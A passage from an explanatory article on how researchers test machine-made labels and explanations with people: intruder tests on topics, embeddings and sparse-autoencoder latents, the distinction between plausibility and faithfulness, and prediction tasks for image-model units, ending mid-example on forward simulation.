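# Human evaluation of machine-generated explanations and labels

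## What is tested when people judge machine-made labels and explanations

Human evaluation of machine-generated explanations and labels means testing with human participants whether the names, descriptions and reasons that AI systems produce make sense to people and are correct. It is part of interpretability research (explainable AI is a near synonym), which aims to make AI models understandable. A trained model consists of numbers, often billions, and nobody wrote down what each one is for. The labels and explanations for its parts or outputs usually come from a program too, so someone has to check them.

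The practice predates large language models. Topic models, programs that sort documents into themes, were already popular by 2009. That year, in *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues pointed out that most papers either asserted that the themes were meaningful or printed a few samples. The team instead tested the themes with paid online workers.

### The things under test

Participants mostly judge labels and explanations. A label is a short machine-made name or category for data, a topic, or a unit inside a network. An explanation is a machine-made account of why a model gave an output or what a part of the model responds to. Papers do not use these terms consistently, and different papers may call the same sentence about a neuron an "interpretation", a "description" or an "explanation".

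The simplest thing people judge is a topic, a machine-made list of related words. Chang and colleagues got this one from New York Times articles: "play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director, stage". The program supplies only the list; a name such as "show business" must come from a person or another program. People also judge labels in the everyday sense, which are categories a classifier assigns to texts, such as "positive" for a film review. A third kind of output describes what a unit inside a network responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) includes a description that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", for a unit active on phrases like "were forced to retreat".

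For image models, the explanation is often a highlight over the pixels that most influenced the output. One image classifier had learned to recognise horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them, so an accurate highlight would cover the tag and not the horse. A model can also write out a reason for its answer, such as that a defendant is likely to reoffend because he has three earlier convictions.

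The standard of correctness depends on what is being judged. The label "positive" is correct if the review is positive, which anyone who can read the review can check. The reason about the defendant can be wrong because he does not have three convictions or because the model did not use them, so a reason can be accurate about the case and still be wrong about the model.

### Why sparse autoencoders need labels

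Many of the units that now need labels come from sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of activations, one number per neuron. Reading the neurons singly does not get far, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual account of this is superposition: the network holds more concepts than it has neurons, and stores each concept as a pattern across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull the patterns apart. It turns the activation list *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from it:

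*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *d*ⱼ is the fixed pattern of unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is how strongly that unit is active. Each unit is called a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that few latents are active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with about 80 to 320 active at a time depending on the setting.

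A latent comes out of training without a name, as a pattern of numbers and a record of the texts on which it is active, called its activating examples. To learn what it responds to, somebody has to read those texts and find what they share. Doing this by hand for 73,728 latents is impractical, so language models do it. Paulo and colleagues show a model 40 activating examples per latent and ask for a short description, which they estimate costs 200 dollars per million latents. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to do something similar for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 in its 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and the vast majority of those descriptions scored poorly.

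### Understood, judged correct, correct

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) illustrates its method with a latent labelled "units of measurement", whose examples include "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat". Researchers could show a participant the label and a few such phrases, then assess whether she understands the label, whether she judges it correct, and whether it is in fact correct.

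If a person can pick out "the dog was walking in" as a phrase that does not go with the rest, she has understood the group, even without a label. Paulo and Belrose therefore define a latent as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not anyone can put the pattern into words. The coherence of a machine-made group is the degree to which people can see that its members belong together.

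Readers can find a label easy to read and still disagree about what it covers. "Units of measurement" is easy English, yet one reader counts days as a unit and another thinks only of length and weight. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a similar ambiguity in the phrase "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. They remark that explanations often need to be explained themselves.

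A participant's verdict on a label depends on how she reads it and which phrases she sees. If the phrases mention kilograms and tons, she will probably say yes. If they also include "10 days" and she thinks days do not belong, she will say no, even though the latent is the same.

Whether the label is correct is a fact about the latent, and the way to find out is to run new text through the model. Huang and colleagues treat a description as a prediction that the unit is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. They count failures in both directions:

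- precision = the share of inputs fitting the description on which the unit is active
- recall = the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description

If the "units of measurement" latent is inactive on "six miles", precision drops. If it is active on "12 eggs", recall drops.

If the latent responded only to metric units, a page of kilograms, grams and milligrams would look exactly the same. The participant would understand the label and wrongly judge it correct, because nothing on the page would reveal the error. Huang and colleagues found real cases like this when they checked GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but in a test sentence the neuron was active on "Wednesday" and inactive on "Thursday". The researchers also sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had the best automatic scores.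 Even in this sample, the neurons were on average inactive in about a third of the cases where the description applied (precision 0.64), and half of their activity fell outside the description (recall 0.50).

The way programs write labels may be part of the cause. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the examples that most strongly activate a latent are often concise and specific but miss the rest of its activity. Readers presumably accept such descriptions partly because they are concise.

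A label can be wrong even when the latent is readable. If the language model had written "weights" for a latent that is active on all units of measurement, participants would still sort its examples without trouble, but the label would not fit "40 min". *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured such cases in a model that predicts protein structure. It covers 17 latents that had passed an intruder test, in which the evaluator must find the one item that does not belong. The machine-written descriptions were always right about which amino acids a latent responds to, which is unsurprising because the describing model had seen them highlighted. Claims about the surrounding context held in 11 of the 16 cases that could be checked. The paper attributes such failures to the descriptions and does not conclude that the latents are unreadable.

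A participant may also not understand a label that is correct. For example, a biochemist can check the label "zinc-coordination residues", from the Boltz-1 work, but most other people can only take it on trust. OpenAI mentions a more extreme possibility, that neurons may represent concepts people have no words for. A similar problem arises when a model has more information about a question than the person judging its answer, a difference called the knowledge gap here.

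A label can be correct about when a latent is active without being correct about how it affects the model's output. A latent could be active on all units of measurement, and only on those, and still have no effect on what the model writes next. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish what a network encodes from what it uses. To test use, they give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace one neuron's value with the value it takes for a different input, and check whether the answer changes to match. The neurons they tested had little or none of the effect their descriptions suggest.

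### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two standard terms, plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a separate text generator, trained on written explanations, adds a reason to a decision that the model has already made. Such reasons may well sound good, because the generator learned to imitate its training examples, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is independent of whether the model's prediction was right.

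Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending and an explanation of it, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give her, because an obviously bad one would at least put her on her guard.

Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model's computation. The judge has only the explanation, so reading it more carefully cannot tell her whether it is faithful. She can check whether it is coherent, fits the file, and gives the sort of reason she would accept, but these are all tests of plausibility. To compare the explanation with the computation, she would already have to know the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that she would then not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring faithfulness against answers that people have supplied, because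 those answers reflect what people think the model should do, while a faithful explanation of a mistake has to show how the model made it.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, accept those outputs, and do better at their task.

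This argument concerns people's opinions of explanations and does not rule out other ways of using people in a test. In forward simulation, a participant uses an explanation to predict the model's output on a new input, and the experimenter compares the prediction with the real output. The comparison adds evidence about the model that someone who only judges the explanation lacks. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves include forward simulation among the ways to check whether an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. The evidence is still indirect, because an explanation could lead to accurate predictions and still misdescribe how the model produced its outputs.

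Some researchers want faithfulness measured as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Some recent work limits its claims accordingly. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated descriptions of 40 latents without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings, and the paper claims only that its automatic score agrees with human judgements of plausibility.

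### Tests with and without people

The conclusions a test can support also depend on who takes it and what task they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divide evaluations into three types in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors using them to diagnose patients. It gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but it is also the most expensive kind of evaluation. An important baseline is how much explanations written by people would have helped. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, found that application-grounded evaluation was rare in that field.

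Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified version of the real task that keeps its essential features. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand under severe time pressure. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or work out how an input would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). The first of these is a forced choice, in which the options are fixed and the score expected from guessing is known.

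Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula or other proxy, such as how few parts an explanation has, instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

For the "units of measurement" latent, an engineer trying to find out why a model garbles drug doses would be a real user doing a real task. Online workers sorting phrases would be doing a simplified version of that task. A program could compute precision and recall without the engineer or the workers.

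The names are now used somewhat differently. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls its framework "human-grounded" because the framework matches latents with concepts that people had already annotated in images. It requires no user study, so under the 2017 division it is closer to a test without people. Proxy measures can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values, or held them close to random values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Evidently, a latent's description can score well by machine even when the latent reveals little about the model.

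The four main kinds of test that use people are intruder tests, prediction tasks, ratings and decision tasks. In intruder tests and prediction tasks, the model determines the right answer. Ratings have no right answer beyond the raters' opinions unless the experimenter supplies one from another source. Decision tasks need a reference answer, which the experimenter treats as correct when scoring.

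| Test | What the participant sees | What the participant does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an intruder | Items that the model grouped together, plus one from outside the group | Picks the item that does not belong | How often the pick is the planted item |
| Predicting behaviour | A label, an explanation or some examples, and a new input | Predicts whether a unit will be active, or what the model will output | Match with what the unit or model in fact does |
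| Rating | A label or explanation, usually with the material it is about | Gives a grade, or picks the better of two | The grades or preferences, and how far raters agree |
| Deciding | A case, the model's output and its explanation | Makes the decision, accepting or rejecting the output | Match with the reference answer |

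## Finding the item that does not belong

An intruder test measures a group's coherence by adding an item from outside the group and asking people to find it, so they don't have to name the group or grade it. If the original members visibly belong together, the added item should stand out.

### Word intrusion

Chang and colleagues designed the test for topic models. A topic model gives every word in the vocabulary a probability within each topic, and readers usually see only the few most probable words. For each question, they picked a topic at random and took its five most probable words. They then added a random word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six, and asked people which did not belong.

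The sixth word must be improbable in the topic being tested, because otherwise it might really belong there, and probable in another topic, because otherwise people might reject it just for being rare. In the paper's example, almost anyone picks "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. The words car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire have no clear connection, so people more or less guess, with one chance in six of being right.

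The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for a fee. Eight workers completed each job, which had ten questions and paid between 7 and 15 cents. The instructions asked them to judge the meanings of the words and ignore grammar and spelling. The team had also removed proper nouns from the texts, because the questions in early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge.

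The score of a topic is its model precision, the share of participants who pick the planted word:

model precision = participants who pick the planted word ÷ all participants

With eight workers, the score moves in steps of 0.125. A topic from New York Times articles with the top words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" scored high. Another topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers (87.5%) chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the model's own five words, so at most one worker could have found the planted word.

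The seven workers agreed with each other, and presumably they all saw a topic about politics with a stray word in it. A topic with no theme would also score low, but the picks would scatter over the six words. Model precision does not separate these cases, so it helps to look at which words people picked as well as how often they were right. *Topics in the Haystack* (2023) reanalysed the data from these experiments with several formulas meant to find the intruder automatically. The formula that best found the planted word, which used a word's average similarity to the topic's words, was significantly worse at finding the word that people had chosen.

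### Topic intrusion

A model can assign a coherent topic to the wrong documents, so Chang and colleagues added a second test. The participant reads a document's title and first few sentences, and sees four topics, each shown as a list of its eight most probable words. The model assigns the largest shares of the document to three of these topics. The fourth is chosen at random from the topics with a low share, and the participant has to find it.

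Counting right answers would treat all mistakes alike. It is a bigger disagreement, though, to reject a topic that makes up half the document according to the model than one that makes up a tenth. The paper's score, the topic log odds, takes this into account. If *p* stands for the share of the document that the model assigns to a topic, then

topic log odds = average over participants of (log *p* of the true intruder − log *p* of the topic chosen)

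Suppose the model assigns 50%, 30% and 10% of an article to the three real topics and 0.1% to the intruder, and eight people answer. With natural logarithms:

- Six people pick the intruder and score log 0.001 − log 0.001 = 0 each.
- One person picks the 10% topic and scores log 0.001 − log 0.1 = −4.61.
- One person picks the 50% topic and scores log 0.001 − log 0.5 = −6.21.

The sum is −10.82, and dividing by eight gives −1.35. The best possible score is 0, which the article would get if everyone found the intruder.

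As a side effect, the formula penalizes a model more for each human disagreement when the model gives its unlikely topics extremely small shares. If the model had assigned 1% to the intruder instead of 0.1%, the same eight answers would have scored −0.78. Part of a difference between two models' scores may therefore come from these shares rather than from the participants' answers.

Among the Wikipedia articles, "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored high because it was easy for both people and the model to categorize. "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored low, and people's choices differed from the model's.

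### Models that predict well and read badly

Researchers at the time mostly compared topic models by how much probability they assigned to the words of documents left out of training. Chang and colleagues checked whether this measure matched human judgments. They trained three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, on 8,447 New York Times articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and held back a fifth of the documents for testing.

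Across all the models, human scores tended to fall as predictive scores rose. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, was generally the best predictor, but its topics did worst in both tests with people. The team suspects that models with more topics make finer distinctions, which helps prediction but is less useful to a reader.

The models differed little in predictive performance. On the New York Times articles with 100 topics, the correlated model had an average log likelihood of −7.265, compared with −7.276 for latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known alternative. The correlated model had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of corpus and topic number. It did better on the average rank given to words that occurred in a document, where it had the best score in five of the six. The experiment is good evidence that predictive scores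 cannot replace a test with people, but weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics worse, and the paper raises a possible confound. When a model's topics are correlated, the randomly chosen intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being tested, which makes it harder to spot.

### Word embeddings

The same test works for anything that ranks words. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text, and each position is a dimension. Ranking the vocabulary by its values on one dimension gives a group of top words, much like a topic. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) adopted the test from Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, who had used it on embeddings in a 2012 paper. Each question has four top words from one dimension and an intruder that ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but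 in the top 10% of another. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

One question listed "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", with "identity" as the intruder. The team had converted ordinary embeddings, in which nearly every value differs from zero, into longer, sparse ones that were more than 90% zeros. Three judges answered 100 questions for each kind of embedding. They found the intruder 57% of the time with the ordinary embeddings and 71% with the sparse ones.

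Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, ran a larger comparison. SPINE is a sparse autoencoder for word embeddings, so it is an early relative of the ones that researchers now train on language models. For each embedding the team asked about 300 dimensions, gave each question to three Mechanical Turk workers, and counted the majority's pick as the answer, or a random one of the three picks if all differed. They started from two popular embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, and also tested the method of Faruqui and colleagues:

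| Starting embedding | Unchanged | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
| word2vec | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |

SPINE's lead is large, but some of it may be due to tuning. Its developers chose its settings using an automatic coherence measure that correlates with human judgement, whereas they ran the rival method mostly with the settings its authors had recommended.

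An intruder score is informative mainly when compared with other scores from the same study. The rival method scored 71% in the 2015 test by Faruqui and colleagues, but 28% and 42% in the test by Subramanian and colleagues. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each embedding, while Subramanian and colleagues drew theirs at random. The two studies also used different starting embeddings, judges and scoring.

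The workers' answers on the unchanged GloVe embedding show the "taxis" pattern on a larger scale. Their majority pick was right 23% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But if they had been guessing, at least two of the three would have agreed on about 52% of questions and all three on 4%, whereas the actual figures were 76% and 22%. Something in the words led workers to the same choice, but it had little to do with the dimension's ranking.

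### Texts that activate a latent

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to latents, using texts instead of the words used in earlier studies. Many latents are active on several words in a row, so a single word out of context would often not show the pattern. The researchers trained four sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model.

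Each question has four short texts on which the latent is active and one, the intruder, on which it is not, so random guessing is correct 20% of the time. The intruder comes from texts that activate other latents. Each text is 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Markers highlight the tokens on which the latent is active in the four activating texts, and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The number of tokens highlighted in the intruder is the average number highlighted in the activating texts, rounded down.

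The latent also has to respond to the four activating texts with similar strength. Paulo and Belrose sort a latent's activating examples by how strongly it responds and divide the range into ten bands. They draw all four texts from one band and average the results over the bands to get the latent's score. A test built only from the strongest examples would not show whether the latent's weaker activations also make sense.

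The authors served as the evaluators, answering an average of 10 to 20 questions per latent for 105 latents. The questions came in random order so that those about the same latent would rarely follow each other, and the evaluators did not know which band the texts came from. Their mean accuracy was 64% overall and 78% in the highest band. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. It fell with weaker activation but stayed well above chance, and for the most readable latents it stayed above 75% even in the weakest bands. Paulo and Belrose had reported almost the same mean, 65%, in a 2025 version of the paper that covered 56 latents.

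These results come from two people who invented the test, know how sparse autoencoders behave, and could learn from one question to the next, so paid workers might do worse. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is rough because each latent had only three to five questions.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, took the same test with 50 questions per latent. The rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.83, so the model and the humans ranked the latents similarly from readable to unreadable. The humans mostly scored higher, which Paulo and Belrose take as good news because it suggests that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. In a comparison of evaluating models on 56 latents, the correlation with the human scores was between 0.76 and 0.83 for four strong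 models but only 0.52 for a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder 27% of the time.

In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, and the intruder differs only in its band of activation strength. If the latent detects one thing, weak and strong examples should look alike, and accuracy should stay near 20%. If it measures a degree of something, distant bands should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, whether the intruder is stronger or weaker than the other texts.

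The results fit neither account. Accuracy reached 51% when four texts came from the strongest band and the intruder came from the weakest. With four weak texts, accuracy almost never rose above chance, and it dropped to about 13% when the intruder was strong. Perhaps the weak texts have so little in common that the strong one looks like the most typical of the five. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents do not simply detect one thing. But a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did the evaluation in this variant, on 3,700 latents. No people were tested, so we don't know whether they would notice the same differences.

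### From the right pick to an understood group

All these tests rely on the inference that people who found the intruder understood the group. This inference has some support. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports that earlier work had found a strong correlation between word intrusion scores and people's direct ratings of coherence. But a person can find an intruder without understanding much, or miss one despite understanding the group well.

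How much a participant needs to understand depends on the intruder. *SEMIE* (2021), a study of word embeddings for specialist texts, gives the example of "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki" and "kia". Anyone can pick "crumbled", whether they take the other words for car makers, Asian cars or just names, so the right answer does not show which they had in mind. Similarly, "the dog was walking in" is easy to tell apart from phrases like "2000 kg of steel" because it contains no number. Replacing it with "12 eggs" would force the participant to notice the units.

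Closer intruders make the test stricter, but they can also make it unfair. Suppose a topic consists of "doctor", "patient", "nurse", "hospital" and "surgery", and the intruder is "clinic", from another medical topic. A participant could understand the topic and still have to guess. This can happen even when the intruder must have a low probability in the topic being tested, because two topics can share a theme without sharing their top words. Chang and colleagues suspected this confound in the correlated topic model. The problem is less serious for latents, because researchers can check whether a latent is active on an item. If a latent responds only to metric units, "six miles" is a fair intruder, and someone who misses it has not understood what the latent does.

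Using several intruders per group reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky draw. *GraphTMT* (2021), a study of topics in video transcripts, asked only one intrusion question per topic. *Keyword Assisted Embedded Topic Model* (2021) used four intruders for each of five topics and had eight workers answer each question, for 160 answers per model. If eight, eight, seven and one of the eight workers found the four intruders of one topic, the topic would get 24 correct answers out of 32, whereas a test using only the last intruder would get 1 out of 8.

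The topic's average would be 0.75, but a single question could have given it anything from 0.125 to 1. But averaging does not remove bias. If one model has many overlapping topics, its intruders will be closer on average than another model's, no matter how many the experimenter draws, so a fair comparison would also need intruders of similar closeness for each model.

Surface cues such as rarity are a different problem, because they let people pick out the intruder without thinking about meaning. Chang and colleagues guarded against rarity by requiring that the intruder be probable in another topic, but not every later study did. *Word Equations* (2020), which tested sparse word embeddings, drew intruders from the bottom half of a dimension's ranking with no further condition. General knowledge can also help or hinder annotators. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding*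 (2024) removed most named entities from its questions because its texts spanned several decades and annotators would otherwise have needed to know the names.

The highlighting in Paulo and Belrose's test may be such a cue. In the activating texts, the highlighted tokens have something in common, such as "kg" or "tons", but in the intruder they can be any tokens, perhaps "the" and "in". A participant could find the intruder by looking for senseless highlights and ignoring everything else. The high correlation between people and Claude does not rule this out, because both saw the same highlights. One remedy would be to highlight the intruder's tokens on which some other latent is active, which is feasible because every intruder activates other latents. The highlights would then follow a pattern in all five texts, and the participant would have to notice that one pattern differs.

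A forced choice also hides how sure people are. Someone who sees no theme must still pick an item, and will sometimes be right by chance. *GraphTMT* reports the share of "not sure" answers along with its precision score. In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding*, the annotators were 19 master's students in language technology, who could mark that they hesitated between two words or that all the words seemed consistent. Such options distinguish unsure answers from confident ones, but people differ in how readily they admit doubt, and the score expected from guessing is no longer fixed.

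Even when participants confidently find a fair intruder, they show only that they can tell the group from one outsider. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021) followed an intruder test with a more demanding sorting task. Two annotators, working independently, saw two topics, each represented by ten tweets, and assigned ten further tweets to one or the other. The experimenters varied how many of the ten belonged to each topic so that the annotators could not work out the answers by counting. Sorting new tweets requires an idea of the group that extends beyond the examples shown. However, the annotator still only has to tell two topics apart, and a vague idea of each is enough if they are as different as football and tax law.

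None of this tests the label, which participants never see. In the study of user comments, experts also labelled the topics independently, to check whether they understood them the same way. If two experts give the same group of tweets different names, each may find the group coherent but understand it differently.

The test can also include the label. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) refined the 2009 tests for social scientists, who use topics to measure things and so need the names to be right. The software manual on the R Project site lists a task called label intrusion as well as word intrusion. In a test of this kind, participants choose among names instead of the lists of words that Chang and colleagues showed, so a misleading name can lead them to the wrong answer. Another option is to run the same intruder test with and without the label. *Word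 Equations* did something similar, and participants who received hints found the intruder more often (p = .040). A correct label should help in this way, and a wrong one should help less or do harm.

A label can pass these tests and still be too broad or too narrow if none of the items is a borderline case. For example, readers who disagree about whether days are a unit of measurement will all reject "the dog was walking in". The experimenter has to ask about "10 days" to find out how each reader interprets the label, then compare the answers with whether the latent activates on it.

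## Predicting what a feature or a model will do

Asking readers whether a latent will be active on "10 days" is a small prediction test. Researchers in Tübingen developed this kind of test for single units in image classifiers.

### Picking the image that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units in the middle layers of Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. For each question, participants saw nine reference images that activate one unit strongly and nine that activate it least. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 3 before learning the answer.

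The team wanted to know which reference images help most. Some participants' questions used photographs from ImageNet, the classifier's training set. Others used synthetic images made by feature visualization, a popular method in which a program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The argument for synthetic images is that they should contain only what activates the unit. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it will also show noses and fur.

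The ten people in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to half the time with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the questions they got right. The team had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work better than the synthetic images.

A second experiment, with 23 people, gave a similar result (91% against 72%). When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who did not. Accuracy also differed little between randomly chosen units and units hand-picked for being readable.

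Photographs may have had an advantage because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. But participants could also do well by matching whole scenes. If the reference photographs show dogs and one of the two new photographs shows a dog, a participant can choose correctly without knowing that the unit responds to eyes. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how.

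### Covering part of the image

The follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), used a task that participants could not solve by matching scenes. They saw two copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch was where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other was where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. If both copies showed the same dog, for example, they had to know which part of the dog mattered.

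Five groups of 50 online workers answered 18 questions each. Four groups saw different reference images: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds, so the large advantage of photographs had disappeared. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, which suggests that careless answers were not the main problem.

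The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, although it had learned nothing about the units. Its members could use what they already knew about photographs. Because the network recognises objects, covering the main object will often reduce a unit's activation. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the plainer region, such as blue sky. Accuracy with reference images was 67%, only about 4 points higher than with either rule. Without the group that saw no reference images, 67% would have looked like a fair amount of understanding.

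The design of the questions may have lowered scores. A fixed-size square cannot exactly cover the part of a photograph that matters, and in some photographs the unit responded similarly to both positions of the patch. Accuracy tended to be higher when the responses differed more. But these limits applied equally to every group, so they do not explain why synthetic images did no better than the alternatives.

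### Larger models and less extreme images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the earlier task of choosing between two different photographs to test whether larger models, or models trained on more data, are easier to interpret. There were reasons to hope so, since a model with more units has less need for superposition, and models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's. The study covered nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. The team drew 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people answer questions about each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed quality checks that excluded, for example, people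 who missed obvious questions or nearly always clicked on the same position.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Synthetic images again helped less. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs scored somewhat worse. The study found no sign that scale helps within the range it covered, but it could not test the largest vision model of the time because the developers had not released it. The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of 10 percentage points, so they may have missed smaller ones.

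The two photographs in these questions came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. The researchers repeated the test on two of the models with photographs from the 99th percentile. In a collection of a million images, 10,000 would activate the unit more than such a photograph does. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme photographs.

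The harder questions would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its maximum and to something else at lower activations, because the reference images would then show the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which would suggest such a switch, and found none. This is some evidence against a switch, but two concepts could also blend into one smooth distribution. Paulo and Belrose found a similar but milder decline in their intruder test with text. In either case, a score from only the most activating examples overstates how well people can predict the unit in general.

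### Naming the concept, then predicting

Unlike the studies above, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to describe a latent in words as well as predict its activation. It used two latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. Participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 patches marked 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation, and wrote down what they thought the latent responded to. They then scored each patch of ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the latent and five random ones.

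The researchers measured the correlation between these scores and the latent's real ones, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model that worked from written captions of the patches scored 0.66 and 0.88. Most participants had named the right concept, so predicting the scores was harder than naming it. One participant could see how low patches differed from medium ones, but not how medium ones differed from high ones. Someone who knows only the word "branches" can't tell whether a thin twig in the corner of a patch counts for 1, 2 or nothing.

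A few of the new photographs did not activate the latent anywhere, so the right answer was 0 in all 16 patches. Seven of the 16 participants whose answers counted got all or almost all of these right, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A precise label may therefore improve prediction, but the evidence comes from very few people and two latents with unusually plain subjects. The study began with 21 participants, and the researchers removed those whose descriptions were missing or very vague for both latents, so the averages are probably higher than they would have been for everyone.

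### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation of a whole model, people try to predict its output, such as "positive" for a film review, rather than an activation. For counterfactual simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people how to change an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people an input and its output, changed the input themselves, and asked for the new output. They did this because such answers are easier to collect and score in large numbers.

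Either test can measure what explanations contribute if the same people make predictions before and after seeing them:

effect of explanations = accuracy after seeing them − accuracy before

Suppose a model predicts from a person's record whether she earns more than $50,000. Suppose also that it answers "over" whenever the record lists more than 12 years of schooling, and "under" otherwise. The participant does not know this. A forward simulation test in the style of Hase and Bansal would run like this:

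1. She studies 16 records with the model's outputs. Many of the older people got "over", so she suspects that age matters.
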